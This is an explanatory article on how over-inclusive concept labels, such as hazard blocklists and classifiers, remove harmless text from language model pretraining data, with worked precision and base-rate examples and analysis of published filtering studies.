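# The costs of over-inclusive concept labels in language model training data

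## Concept labels on training text and how they come to cover too much

A concept label marks a piece of training text as containing a given concept, such as hazardous biology, abusive language or poor writing. Developers of large language models label text automatically, because their datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, and then delete, hide or tag the labeled text. The target concept is the content a developer wants the label to find. Most labels also catch other content, and a label is over-inclusive if it marks a lot of text that doesn't contain the target concept. For example, deleting everything marked by an over-inclusive label for hazardous biology can remove virology lectures along with instructions for enhancing a virus.

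### What a model learns from its corpus

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text (the corpus), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, attribute a model's knowledge of language and the world to this prediction task. For instance, to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, the model has to have learned the name Virginia Woolf. Data filtering relies on the fact that a model will struggle to learn what its corpus leaves out, whether that is a weapons protocol or how cells divide.

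Researchers measure success in pretraining by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers also use loss as a quick way to estimate what a filter has done. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring field to keep, and compared its models' loss on medical articles with their loss on biology articles.

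Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with good answers. Refusal training is fine-tuning that pairs requests from a forbidden area with refusals. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Filtering happens before fine-tuning, so refusal training has to build on whatever notion of the forbidden area the model formed during pretraining.

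### Setting a label and acting on it

The cheapest way to label documents for a concept is with a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. A computer can check a whole corpus against one by plain text search. A small classifier, which costs more, is a model trained on examples marked yes or no. It gives each new text a score, normally between 0 and 1, and the developer flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. The third method is to give a large language model a written definition of the concept and ask whether a text meets it. Large models handle context best, but running one over an entire corpus is too expensive, so developers tend to have it label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels.

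Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, used this approach on old books and newspapers in the public domain. They wrote a scale from 0 to 3 for five kinds of content (four kinds of discrimination, plus violence), had Llama 3.1 score two million passages against it, and trained a classifier on about 640,000 of the results. To choose and instruct the large model, the team compared its scores with hand annotations of only 15 passages.

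*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined all three methods to identify text on hazardous biology. A large model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had put in a hazardous set, and a second pass cut the terms down to a blocklist of 6,178. Any document with two or more of these terms went on to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, some labelled by experts and the rest by a large model. A stricter version used only the blocklist.

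Labels of this kind serve several purposes. A hazard label marks dangerous knowledge. A toxicity label marks language that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to drive someone out of a discussion, a definition that *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports from earlier work. Developers use quality labels to rank text by its similarity to sources they have chosen as good, and they drop text that ranks low. Quality labels also mark a concept ("bad text") and can cover too much.

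Developers usually delete a flagged document. They can also keep it and use loss masking, which leaves the flagged tokens in place as context for later text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford tried both this and a stricter variant that replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder. A third option is to keep the text and put a tag in front of it, so that the model learns to associate the tag with that kind of content. The choice matters a good deal when a label is wrong, because the model can still learn from a wrongly tagged textbook but not from a deleted one.

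### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to score 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain the target concept. The table gives invented but plausible results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 18 | 80% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 120 | 45 | 75 | 5 | 38% | 90% | 0.53 |
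| 0.05 | 300 | 49 | 251 | 1 | 16% | 98% | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that really contain the target concept: 32 out of 40 in the top row. Recall is the share of documents containing the concept that the label finds: 32 out of 50. As the threshold comes down the label flags more of everything, so recall rises and precision falls. Google's machine learning course describes this opposite movement as the common pattern for classifiers in general. F1 folds the two numbers into one, their harmonic mean:

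F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so the bottom row scores badly despite its 98% recall.

An over-inclusive label has low precision, but its overall precision may not show how many harmless documents the last reduction in the threshold added. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 finds 13 more target documents and flags 67 more harmless ones, about five for each target document. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 finds four more and flags 176 more harmless ones, or 44 for each. Someone deciding whether to lower a threshold needs to know this ratio of added harmless documents to added target documents.

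Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is nearly useless when the concept is rare, because a classifier that flagged nothing would still be correct on 950 of these 1,000 documents. Precision also depends on how rare the concept is. If the same 50 documents were mixed with 9,950 harmless ones instead of 950, the same classifier at the same 0.3 threshold would still get 45 hits, but false alarms would grow from 75 to nearly 800, and precision would drop from 38% to about 5%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the documents contain the concept may therefore be a poor guide to precision on the open web.

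### Where the excess comes from

A label can cover too much because its written definition is too broad. O'Brien and colleagues defined their target as the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test. The experts who wrote the test wanted questions that are close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. One of its six topics is research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A sample question asks which vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which anyone working on gene therapy needs to know. The definition is a reasonable proxy for research, because nobody wants to publish a test of the real hazard, but it would be too broad for a working product. Measuring precision does not reveal this problem, because a classifier could apply the definition perfectly and still remove text worth keeping. Developers can find the problem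 by reading documents that the label flagged correctly and judging whether they should be removed.

Often the definition is fine but the classifier has learned to react to surface words. When Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on their historical texts, words such as "fear" and "army" raised the scores, as did long stretches of capital letters. Blocklists have the same problem because they match words without considering context. One slur from the commonly used lists appeared repeatedly in a set of old newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or another animal. The hazard blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and the name of a commercial DNA extraction kit. They included a term if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, so a term could qualify even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology.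 Requiring two terms per document helps with a news story that mentions coronaviruses once, but probably helps much less with a biology paper, which will have a dozen.

Large models make a subtler version of the same mistake. Arnett and colleagues wrote a scale that distinguishes describing violence from promoting it. Text that mentions violence objectively gets a 0, so a plain report of a battle should score 0. Yet Llama 3.1 and the other models they tried were sensitive to nearly any description of violent events.

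Labels can also cover too much because most filters apply them to whole documents, while the target concept may take up only a sentence. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every document that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words, so a single quotation could rule out a long and otherwise harmless page. Classifiers can cause the same problem. The one that O'Brien and colleagues used takes in at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so they cut longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If such a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, a harmless document of one chunk has a 2% risk of deletion, but a harmless book of twenty chunks has a risk of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. In practice, errors will tend to cluster in the same books, which lowers the figure somewhat. Textbooks and review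 articles are more exposed to this risk because they are long. Rathi and Radford favour labelling single tokens, which is one response to the problem.

Finally, developers set thresholds low on purpose, because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues write that they "erred on the side of over-filtering". Their classifier scores documents between 0 and 1, and they set the threshold at 0.0105, so a score barely above 1% was enough to remove a document. At that threshold, the classifier stage removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining, compared with about 2% in a milder version with the threshold at 0.5. Rathi and Radford by default chose the threshold with the highest F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. That is also a judgement, though a less visible one, about how bad misses are relative to false alarms.

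There is a serious case for the low threshold, because a capable model may learn a good deal from the few hazardous documents that slip through, and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded. Whether the case holds for a given label depends on how much recall the final reduction in the threshold adds, and the worked example suggests that it can add very little. A low threshold also makes the other faults worse. For example, a stray technical word that may not be enough to flag a document at 0.5 may well be enough at 0.01.

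### Three kinds of cost

The text that an over-inclusive label wrongly covers tends to resemble the target concept, so the harm is concentrated in particular areas. The model may lose knowledge of the near domain, the legitimate field that shares words, sources and ideas with the target concept, as general biology does with biological weapons. The training data may lose some or all of the writing by certain groups of people if the words they use, or the words others use about them, resemble those associated with the concept. The model may also get worse at handling the target concept, because refusing a dangerous request or spotting an abusive message requires some ability to recognize one.

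## Measuring how much benign text a label flags

All three costs arise when a label flags harmless text, so the first check on a label is to estimate its precision on the corpus the developer plans to filter. Researchers often report precision or F1 on a test set instead, which can be very different from precision on that corpus.

### One classifier, two precisions

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hazardous documents and 2% of harmless ones. The 2% is its false-positive rate. On a balanced test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, it flags 950 hazardous documents and 20 harmless ones. Of the 970 flagged documents, 950 are hazardous, so its precision is about 98%.

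Now run it over a million web documents, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous. It still catches 950 of the 1,000 hazardous documents. But there are now 999,000 harmless documents, and 2% of them is 19,980. Precision is 950/20,930, or about 4.5%. The classifier hasn't changed at all, yet a developer who deletes what it flags loses 21 harmless documents for every hazardous one. In general:

precision = (recall × s) / (recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s))

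where s is the share of documents that contain the target concept. When recall is already high, raising it further hardly changes the result. Perfect recall would lift precision in this example from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 8.7%. For half of the flagged documents to be hazardous, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

Test sets are usually too small to confirm a rate that low. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless test documents, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be 0.3%, and at one hazardous document in 1,000 that would mean a precision of only 24%. It takes less work to apply the label to the corpus, or a random slice of it, and have someone read a few hundred of the flagged documents. This measures precision directly, without having to guess how rare the concept is.

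The formula also assumes that the false-positive rate is the same on the corpus as on the test set. The two rates rarely match, because the harmless examples in a test set may be much closer to the target concept, or much further from it, than ordinary web text.

### How one hazard blocklist was built

O'Brien and colleagues built a hazard filter for *Deep Ignorance* and published enough numbers for readers to check it in several ways. They started from two sets of biomedical papers that came with WMDP-Bio. One set has 24,453 papers containing the knowledge the test covers, and the other has 66,360 on general biology.

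Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted terms from the hazardous papers. The team instructed it to skip common English words and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but the plural, "coronaviruses", still ended up on the final list. Llama then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk, without the paper it came from. These criteria were also generous, since a term had to match only one of them. The team then applied the 40% cutoff for a term's occurrences in hazardous papers, which they had chosen by trying several values on a validation set.

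A random sample of 100 of the 6,178 terms includes some specialized names of viruses and viral vectors. It also includes "bioinformatics", "immune complexes", "memory b cells", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and "taq dna polymerase" (an enzyme widely used in laboratories to copy DNA). Two such terms are enough to flag a document, so a lecture on how the body makes blood and immune cells could easily be flagged.

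The 40% rule is less strict than it sounds. The training set had about four other papers for each hazardous one, so a term could have 40% of its occurrences in hazardous papers by being roughly two and a half times as common there as in the rest. Hazardous papers are a much smaller share of biology on the web. If there were 100 ordinary biology papers for each hazardous one, the same term would have only about 2.5% of its occurrences in hazardous papers. The base-rate problem was therefore already present when the team chose the words.

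### What its precision figures mean

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contained papers that experts had sorted, plus some of those papers rewritten by machine as lectures, exams and articles. The second added web documents. The last row of the table comes from adding up the team's counts of labelled web documents.

| Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
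| Expert-sorted papers and their rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, with web documents added | 44.02% | 98.21% |
| Flagged web documents only, as judged by Llama | 11.4% | not measurable |

For the set in the first row, the reported precision, recall and accuracy (68.75%) imply that about 43% of the documents were hazardous and that the blocklist flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The harmless documents were mostly general biology, so the blocklist is fairly poor at telling the target concept from its near domain, even though its recall is excellent.

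The 44% in the second row is the blocklist's precision on a mix of two very different kinds of text, not on the web as a whole, and it would change if the team mixed them in other proportions. The team had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, then put part of them in the test set. Every harmless document among them counted as a false alarm, and every hazardous one counted as a correct detection, which is why recall rose slightly when the test got harder.

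The labelled web documents are more informative by themselves. Llama classified 8,538 of 74,865 (11.4%) as on target. If the team drew the documents at random from those the blocklist flagged, this percentage estimates the blocklist's precision on the web, with Llama's labels used in place of an expert's. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, because it contains no hazardous pages that the blocklist missed.

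### What the removal shares imply

A second estimate comes from how much the filters removed. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining corpus's roughly 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million. The milder two-stage version, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, removed 0.94%, or about 3.9 million.

If the classifier is right, about one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed was hazardous (0.94/8.42), and the other 31 million or so were harmless. This estimate holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, as long as its misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. If it found only half of the hazardous documents the blocklist removed and raised no false alarms, the true share would be two in nine. If it missed nothing but half of what it flagged was harmless, the share would be one in 18.

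One in nine is very close to the 11.4% from Llama's labels, but the team trained the classifier partly on those labels, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Any bias in Llama's judgement probably carried over to the classifier. Llama's instructions were to mark borderline text as on target, and to lean the same way for technical text about COVID, so any bias was probably towards marking too much text as on target. An expert using a stricter definition would likely put the share below one in nine.

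The same blocklist was more precise in the last phase of pretraining, where the corpus contained many more scientific papers. It removed 9.36% of documents there, and the milder filter removed 2.02%, so by the same reasoning, more than one in five of the documents the blocklist removed were on target. Precision depends on both the label and the corpus, so a developer who reuses someone else's label on a new corpus needs to estimate precision again.

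A test set can overstate both the false-positive rate and the precision that a blocklist would have on the web. The blocklist wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the expert-sorted set, about seven times the rate on the web, which was about 7.5% if the classifier is right. Its precision was still about five times as high on that set as on the web, because 43% of the set's documents were hazardous, compared with only around 1% of web documents.

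### What the filters removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues did not evaluate their filters on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They read a few randomly chosen documents from each source in the last phase of pretraining and concluded that the filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They kept that warning in the 2026 peer-reviewed version.

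The paper prints two removed documents from each of six sources. These are documents that the second stage failed to clear, with the classifier at its very low threshold. They include a report from the web corpus on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's StackExchange question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. A set of English-to-French translation exercises was also removed, possibly because one sentence concerned drought monitoring, or because the team had trained the classifier only on English.

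The documents from Semantic Scholar, a collection of scientific papers, are harder to judge. One reviews whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, and the other measures small RNA molecules in the blood of people with hepatitis B. Both are technical writing about infection, which the filter targeted, though neither is about making a pathogen more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues don't list them as errors. Anyone estimating precision has to decide whether to count such documents as errors, and that decision can change the estimate more than any obvious mistake, because scientific papers made up a large part of what the filters removed.

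In a blog post on the same work, O'Brien and colleagues write that removing so much text did little harm on most benchmarks, and that they came to see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much. That may be right for the knowledge their benchmarks covered. Low precision means that many of the flagged documents are harmless, but how much losing them damages a model has to be measured separately. Measuring precision costs less, and a developer can do it before paying for any training.

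### Why synthetic tests mislead

Researchers often lack labelled hazardous documents, so they have a language model write some. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to make harmless test documents, and had a version of the same model without refusal training answer questions from WMDP to make harmful ones.

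They compared several kinds of classifier on these documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counted as harmful, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Other methods scored lower, including a simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words and one that checked whether a model trained on harmful text could predict a document unusually well. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding the prompted Sonnet as a second step.

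The second step made the filter worse. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the trained model's score on questions about weapons, but filtering with both steps raised it slightly. The rise was small enough that it could be noise, but a filter that removes hazardous text should have lowered the score, and the classifier that had scored best on the test didn't help do that. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, that the definition of harm is too subtle to put in a prompt, and that the small model had learned more of it from examples.

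Both explanations are plausible, but the test's design supports the first. Every test document was an answer to an exam question, and the two classes came from different exams, so a classifier could do well by recognizing which exam a document resembled. The test included nothing like a news report about a pandemic, a patient forum or a badly scanned journal article. Labels tend to be wrong on such documents because they share words with the target concept without sharing its purpose, or the reverse.

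Sonnet also wrote the documents that it later classified. A model's writing tends to state its subject explicitly and follow a regular form, which may make it easier for the same model to classify than text by thousands of different people. The small classifier had less of this advantage, so a gap of 0.02 in F1 may partly reflect Sonnet's having written the test documents.

F1 is also insensitive to the errors that matter here. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.96 could come from 96% recall and a 4% false-positive rate. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, that classifier would have a precision of 2.3%, and one with 94% recall and a 6% false-positive rate, which gives an F1 of 0.94, would have a precision of 1.5%. A developer would normally set a stricter threshold for a real filter, and a ranking of classifiers at one threshold may not hold at another.

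O'Brien and colleagues' test set has some of the same weakness. About two-thirds of its hazardous documents were rewrites by a small Llama model, which the team added because papers alone would have left out the other forms in which knowledge appears. They kept every rewrite in the same split as its original so that the classifier could not score well by remembering a paper from training. Their real web documents were a further improvement, though Llama labeled them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has a similar limit. Rathi and Radford's document classifier has an F1 of 0.941, but it was scored against Claude Sonnet 4's labels, so the number measures agreement with Sonnet.

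Real examples of weapons knowledge are scarce and risky to handle, so synthetic documents are still useful for ruling out classifiers that plainly don't work, but they shouldn't be used to choose between two good ones. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what their filter had flagged in the real data and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. That is the right kind of check, but they don't report how many documents they read or what share matched.

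### Estimating precision on the corpus

A developer can use ordinary survey sampling to measure how much benign text a label flags, without a hazardous test set. The developer runs the label over the real corpus, or a random slice of it, and keeps the score and source of each flagged document. The developer then divides the flagged documents into score bands, and experts read a random sample from each. The table gives an invented example in which a label has flagged a million documents.

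| Score band | Flagged documents | Read by experts | On target | Precision in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 150,000 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 250,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 600,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The experts found 196 documents on target out of 600, but the label's precision isn't 33%, because the lowest band holds most of the flagged text and supplied only a third of the sample. Each band has to count in proportion to its size:

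precision = 0.15 × 75% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.60 × 3% ≈ 18%

The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the sum, over all bands, of the band's squared weight times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the precision in the band and n is the number of documents read from it. The margin here is about 2 percentage points, so the interval for overall precision runs from roughly 16% to 20%. A simple random sample of 600 flagged documents would have given a margin of about 3 points.

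Separate results for each band also reveal differences that a single overall figure would hide. In the lowest band, the label removes about 32 harmless documents for each one on target. This estimate is loose because it rests on only six hits. A Wilson interval, a standard method that copes with small counts, puts the on-target share between 1.4% and 6.4%, or between 70 and 15 harmless documents per hit. If the choice of threshold depends on where in that range the true value lies, the experts should read more documents from this band and fewer from the top one. A blocklist gives no score, but its documents can be grouped into bands by the number of different terms they match.

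Each source also needs its own sample, because an average can hide a source where the label fails almost completely. O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the StackExchange documents their filters removed were probably false alarms, and that the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter disagreed far more about StackExchange than about scientific papers or general web pages. A developer with two labels can start by sampling the sources where they disagree most. Two documents per source are too few for an estimate. If both are harmless, the interval for that source's precision still runs up to 66%. Sampling 50 documents for each combination of three score bands and six sources gives 900 documents, which would take 75 hours to read at five minutes each, a modest expense next to a pretraining run.

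The experts should work from the written definition of the target concept, without seeing the score, and two of them should label part of the sample independently so the developer can report how often they agree. They also need a category for borderline text. The developer can then report precision twice, once counting borderline documents as on target and once counting them as harmless. If the two figures are far apart, the developer should revise the definition before working on the classifier. It helps to count tokens as well as documents, since a wrongly flagged textbook is a bigger loss than a wrongly flagged forum post.

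Finally, someone has to read the errors and sort them by cause. An oil report and a basketball article that both mention the pandemic suggest a problem with particular words. French translation exercises suggest that the classifier's training data lacked that kind of text. Experts may disagree on whether flagging a review of infections in Crohn's disease is an error at all, and a better classifier would not settle that.

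## Testing what hazard filters cost in biology, chemistry and security

Deleting harmless text may have little effect on what a model learns if many other pages cover the same material. Thousands of web pages explain how white blood cells work, so a model could still learn the subject if a filter removed a third of them. If only a handful of pages describe a rare enzyme, removing them may prevent the model from learning about it at all. The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train one model with the deleted text and another without it, then compare them.

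### How paired training works

In paired training, a developer trains two models that differ only in whether their data is filtered. Both have the same architecture (the layout of the network), number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and settings, and they train on the same number of tokens. Any difference between their scores then comes from either the filter or chance. Chance matters because even two runs on identical data produce slightly different models if they start from different random numbers.

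The developer needs to test the model on the target concept, the near domain and distant subjects such as history or programming. Scores on the target concept should fall, or the filter isn't working. Scores on the near domain show whether the label was too broad. Scores on distant subjects should hardly change. If they change much, either chance variation in the scores is large or the filter deleted material nobody expected it to.

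Training both a filtered and an unfiltered model for comparison is expensive. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and each run used 128 high-end processors for about five days. Their computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. At prices like these, researchers tend to train only one large model per filter, which makes it hard to tell a small loss in performance from chance variation.

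### What replaces the removed text

Deleting text leaves a gap in the training data, and the measured damage to the model depends on how the developer fills that gap. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens includes 4 billion tokens of biology, and a filter deletes 2 billion of those, most of them harmless.

| How the developer fills the gap | Total tokens | Biology tokens | What the pair measures |
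|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it empty | 98 billion | 2 billion | Loss of the deleted text, plus 2% less training |
| Adds random text that passed the filter | 100 billion | about 2.04 billion | Loss of the deleted text, plus extra practice on everything else |
| Adds new biology that passed the filter | 100 billion | 4 billion | Loss of whatever only the deleted text could teach |

The near domain will usually look best when new biology fills the gap, even though the filter is the same in all three cases.

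Researchers have made up for the removed text in different ways. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of examples. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training steps fixed and used only the text that remained. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text in the main phase of pretraining. For one version of the last phase, they replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

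All of these experiments are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things. A developer should handle the gap in the test pair the same way they plan to handle it in the real training run. If they plan to fill it with random web pages, a pair that filled it with science will probably understate the loss.

### How a general average can hide the loss

The experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They trained small models (254 million parameters) on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with whichever of 64 topics scored highest in Wikipedia's own classifier. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A strict filter also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because they considered these the most likely to contain some biology.

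They then measured loss on articles that none of the models had seen, averaging over three runs. Both filtered models had a lower final loss than the unfiltered one on culture, geography, history and society, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. Judged by this result alone, filtering would appear to improve a model, and the strict filter would appear to be the better choice because it also removed more biology.

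On medicine, chemistry and earth science, by contrast, the unfiltered model did best, the weak filter raised the loss, and the strict filter raised it further. For a given amount of biology removed, the weak filter now did better than the strict one.

The two filters also help to separate two causes of near-domain loss. The weak filter left the medical articles in place, yet the model still got worse at medicine, presumably because biology articles explain background that medical articles omit. Even a perfectly precise label would cause some loss of this kind. The further loss under the strict filter comes from deleting articles in neighbouring fields, and a developer can avoid it with a narrower label. The separation isn't exact, because an article with only one topic label may be half biology and half medicine, so the weak filter will have deleted some medical text too.

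Benchmarks that cover many subjects can hide the loss in the same way. The general knowledge test MMLU has 57 topics, and O'Brien and colleagues treat four of them as biological. If every topic counts equally, a filter that lowered a model's score by ten points in all four would lower its overall score by 40/57, or 0.7 points. Readers could easily dismiss that drop as noise, although ten points could be half of what a small model knows about biology.

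### Scoring a loss against chance

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four choices per question, so a fall of three points means more if the model started at 34% than if it started at 80%. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance) / (accuracy without filter − chance)

On the WMDP questions about weapons, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, while guessing would score 25%. The filtered model therefore kept (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7, or 0.67, of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. The loss is reported as a 33% relative reduction, although the raw difference is only 2.9 points.

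For prose and computer code they used perplexity, which falls as a model improves, so they turned it round:

relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.2, for example, the score would be 0.98. On both scales, 1 means no change and anything lower means worse performance.

The formula puts different tests on one scale, but it also magnifies noise when the unfiltered model scores close to chance. Chen's team gives each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If that is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. The same problem affects near-domain tests. For a model that scores 30% on a four-choice test, losing one point counts as a 20% reduction.

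To measure the filter's side effects, Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and tested each model on prose, code, mathematics, all of MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they called natural science. They observed that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance on natural science, the domain closest to the filtered material, so they used those scores to compare their filters.

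Chen's team chose a threshold of 0.939, at which none of the five harmless tests showed a significant drop. Their filter deleted only documents that their classifier scored very high, whereas O'Brien's filter acted on scores barely above 1%. The two classifiers' scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a developer can get part of the benefit without a very low threshold. But Chen's team picked this threshold after seeing results at several, and the best of several noisy results tends to look slightly better than it would in a repeat experiment.

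The mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others, with no clear pattern. Deleting text about weapons is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics at one threshold and harm it at the next, so most of this variation is probably chance. Similar noise in the natural science scores could have hidden a small loss, though mathematics may be a noisier test than the others.

### What a broad blocklist cost a larger model

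O'Brien and colleagues trained five models that differed only in how the data for the two phases of pretraining was filtered. In each phase, they either left the data unfiltered, removed every document that the blocklist flagged, or removed only the documents that both the blocklist and the classifier flagged. In the second phase, using the blocklist alone removed nearly twice as many documents as requiring both to flag a document.

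They measured knowledge of the target with WMDP-Bio questions in two formats. In the first, the prompt includes all four choices. In the second, it includes only the question, and the team compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing would score 25% in both. They measured general ability with MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The table gives percentages, and its last column shows the general average without LAMBADA.

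| Main phase | Last phase | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average | Without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 | 56.05 | 59.04 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.53 | 58.28 |
| Blocklist | Both | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 57.88 | 59.16 |
| Both | Both | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 | 57.37 | 59.22 |
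| Both | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 | 56.22 | 58.68 |

The third model's general average is almost two points above the unfiltered model's, but only 0.1 points above it without LAMBADA, which amounts to no difference. LAMBADA scores are too unstable to show that filtering helped. The unfiltered model scores 47.08% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.87% in another one in the same paper, and some extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the score by almost ten points.

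MMLU is more informative. Both models that had only the blocklist in the last phase lost about 1.7 points, while those that also had the classifier in that phase lost 0.1 and 1.0. This fits the blocklist's trouble with biology papers, since the last phase was rich in scientific text. If the 1.7-point losses are real, the blocklist must also have lowered scores in other subjects, because the four biological topics would each have to fall by about 24 points to produce such a drop alone.

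This result is uncertain for two reasons. Two models in the table had the same filter in the last phase but different filters in the main phase, and the one that lost less text scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU. Deleting less text shouldn't do more harm, so differences of around a point may well be chance. The replacement text also differed. When the team added the classifier in the last phase, they filled the gap with other technical documents, which may themselves have raised the MMLU score.

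Even so, the comparison gives little support to the broader filter. By Chen's formula, using the blocklist throughout training removed 42% of the above-chance score on WMDP-Bio with the choices shown, and 9% on MMLU. Adding the classifier in the last phase removed 50% on WMDP-Bio and 0.5% on MMLU. The blocklist alone did slightly better with the choices hidden, but both models were within two points of chance, so deleting almost twice as much text in the last phase removed very little additional hazardous knowledge. Developers accept some loss of capability from filtering because knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore through later fine-tuning than knowledge that safety training has only suppressed. This is a reason to prefer the broader filter only if it removes more of the target knowledge.

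None of this directly measures the near domain. For that, O'Brien and colleagues made a separate test from MMLU's school and college biology questions, which they describe as relevant to biology but benign. They chart the results, but their table comparing all the filter combinations omits this test, and their written conclusion that filtering caused no apparent net loss covers only subjects outside biology. They also left virology and medical genetics out of the test because those topics overlap with WMDP-Bio. That makes the test cleaner, but it also excludes the legitimate knowledge that the filter was most likely to remove. Medical students need to know virology, so a developer who wants to measure the full loss should report virology results separately.

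### A filter with almost no spill-over

Near-domain losses aren't inevitable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. During training, such a model predicts amino acids that have been hidden in a protein's sequence. The team deleted viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter deleted the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. Their broadest deleted all viral proteins and other proteins that closely resemble them, 4.8% in total.

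On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and 0.008 nats corresponds to a change of about 0.8% in perplexity. The team also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 nats and showed that the true change almost certainly lay within it. This is more convincing than finding no significant drop, which can also happen when a test is too small.

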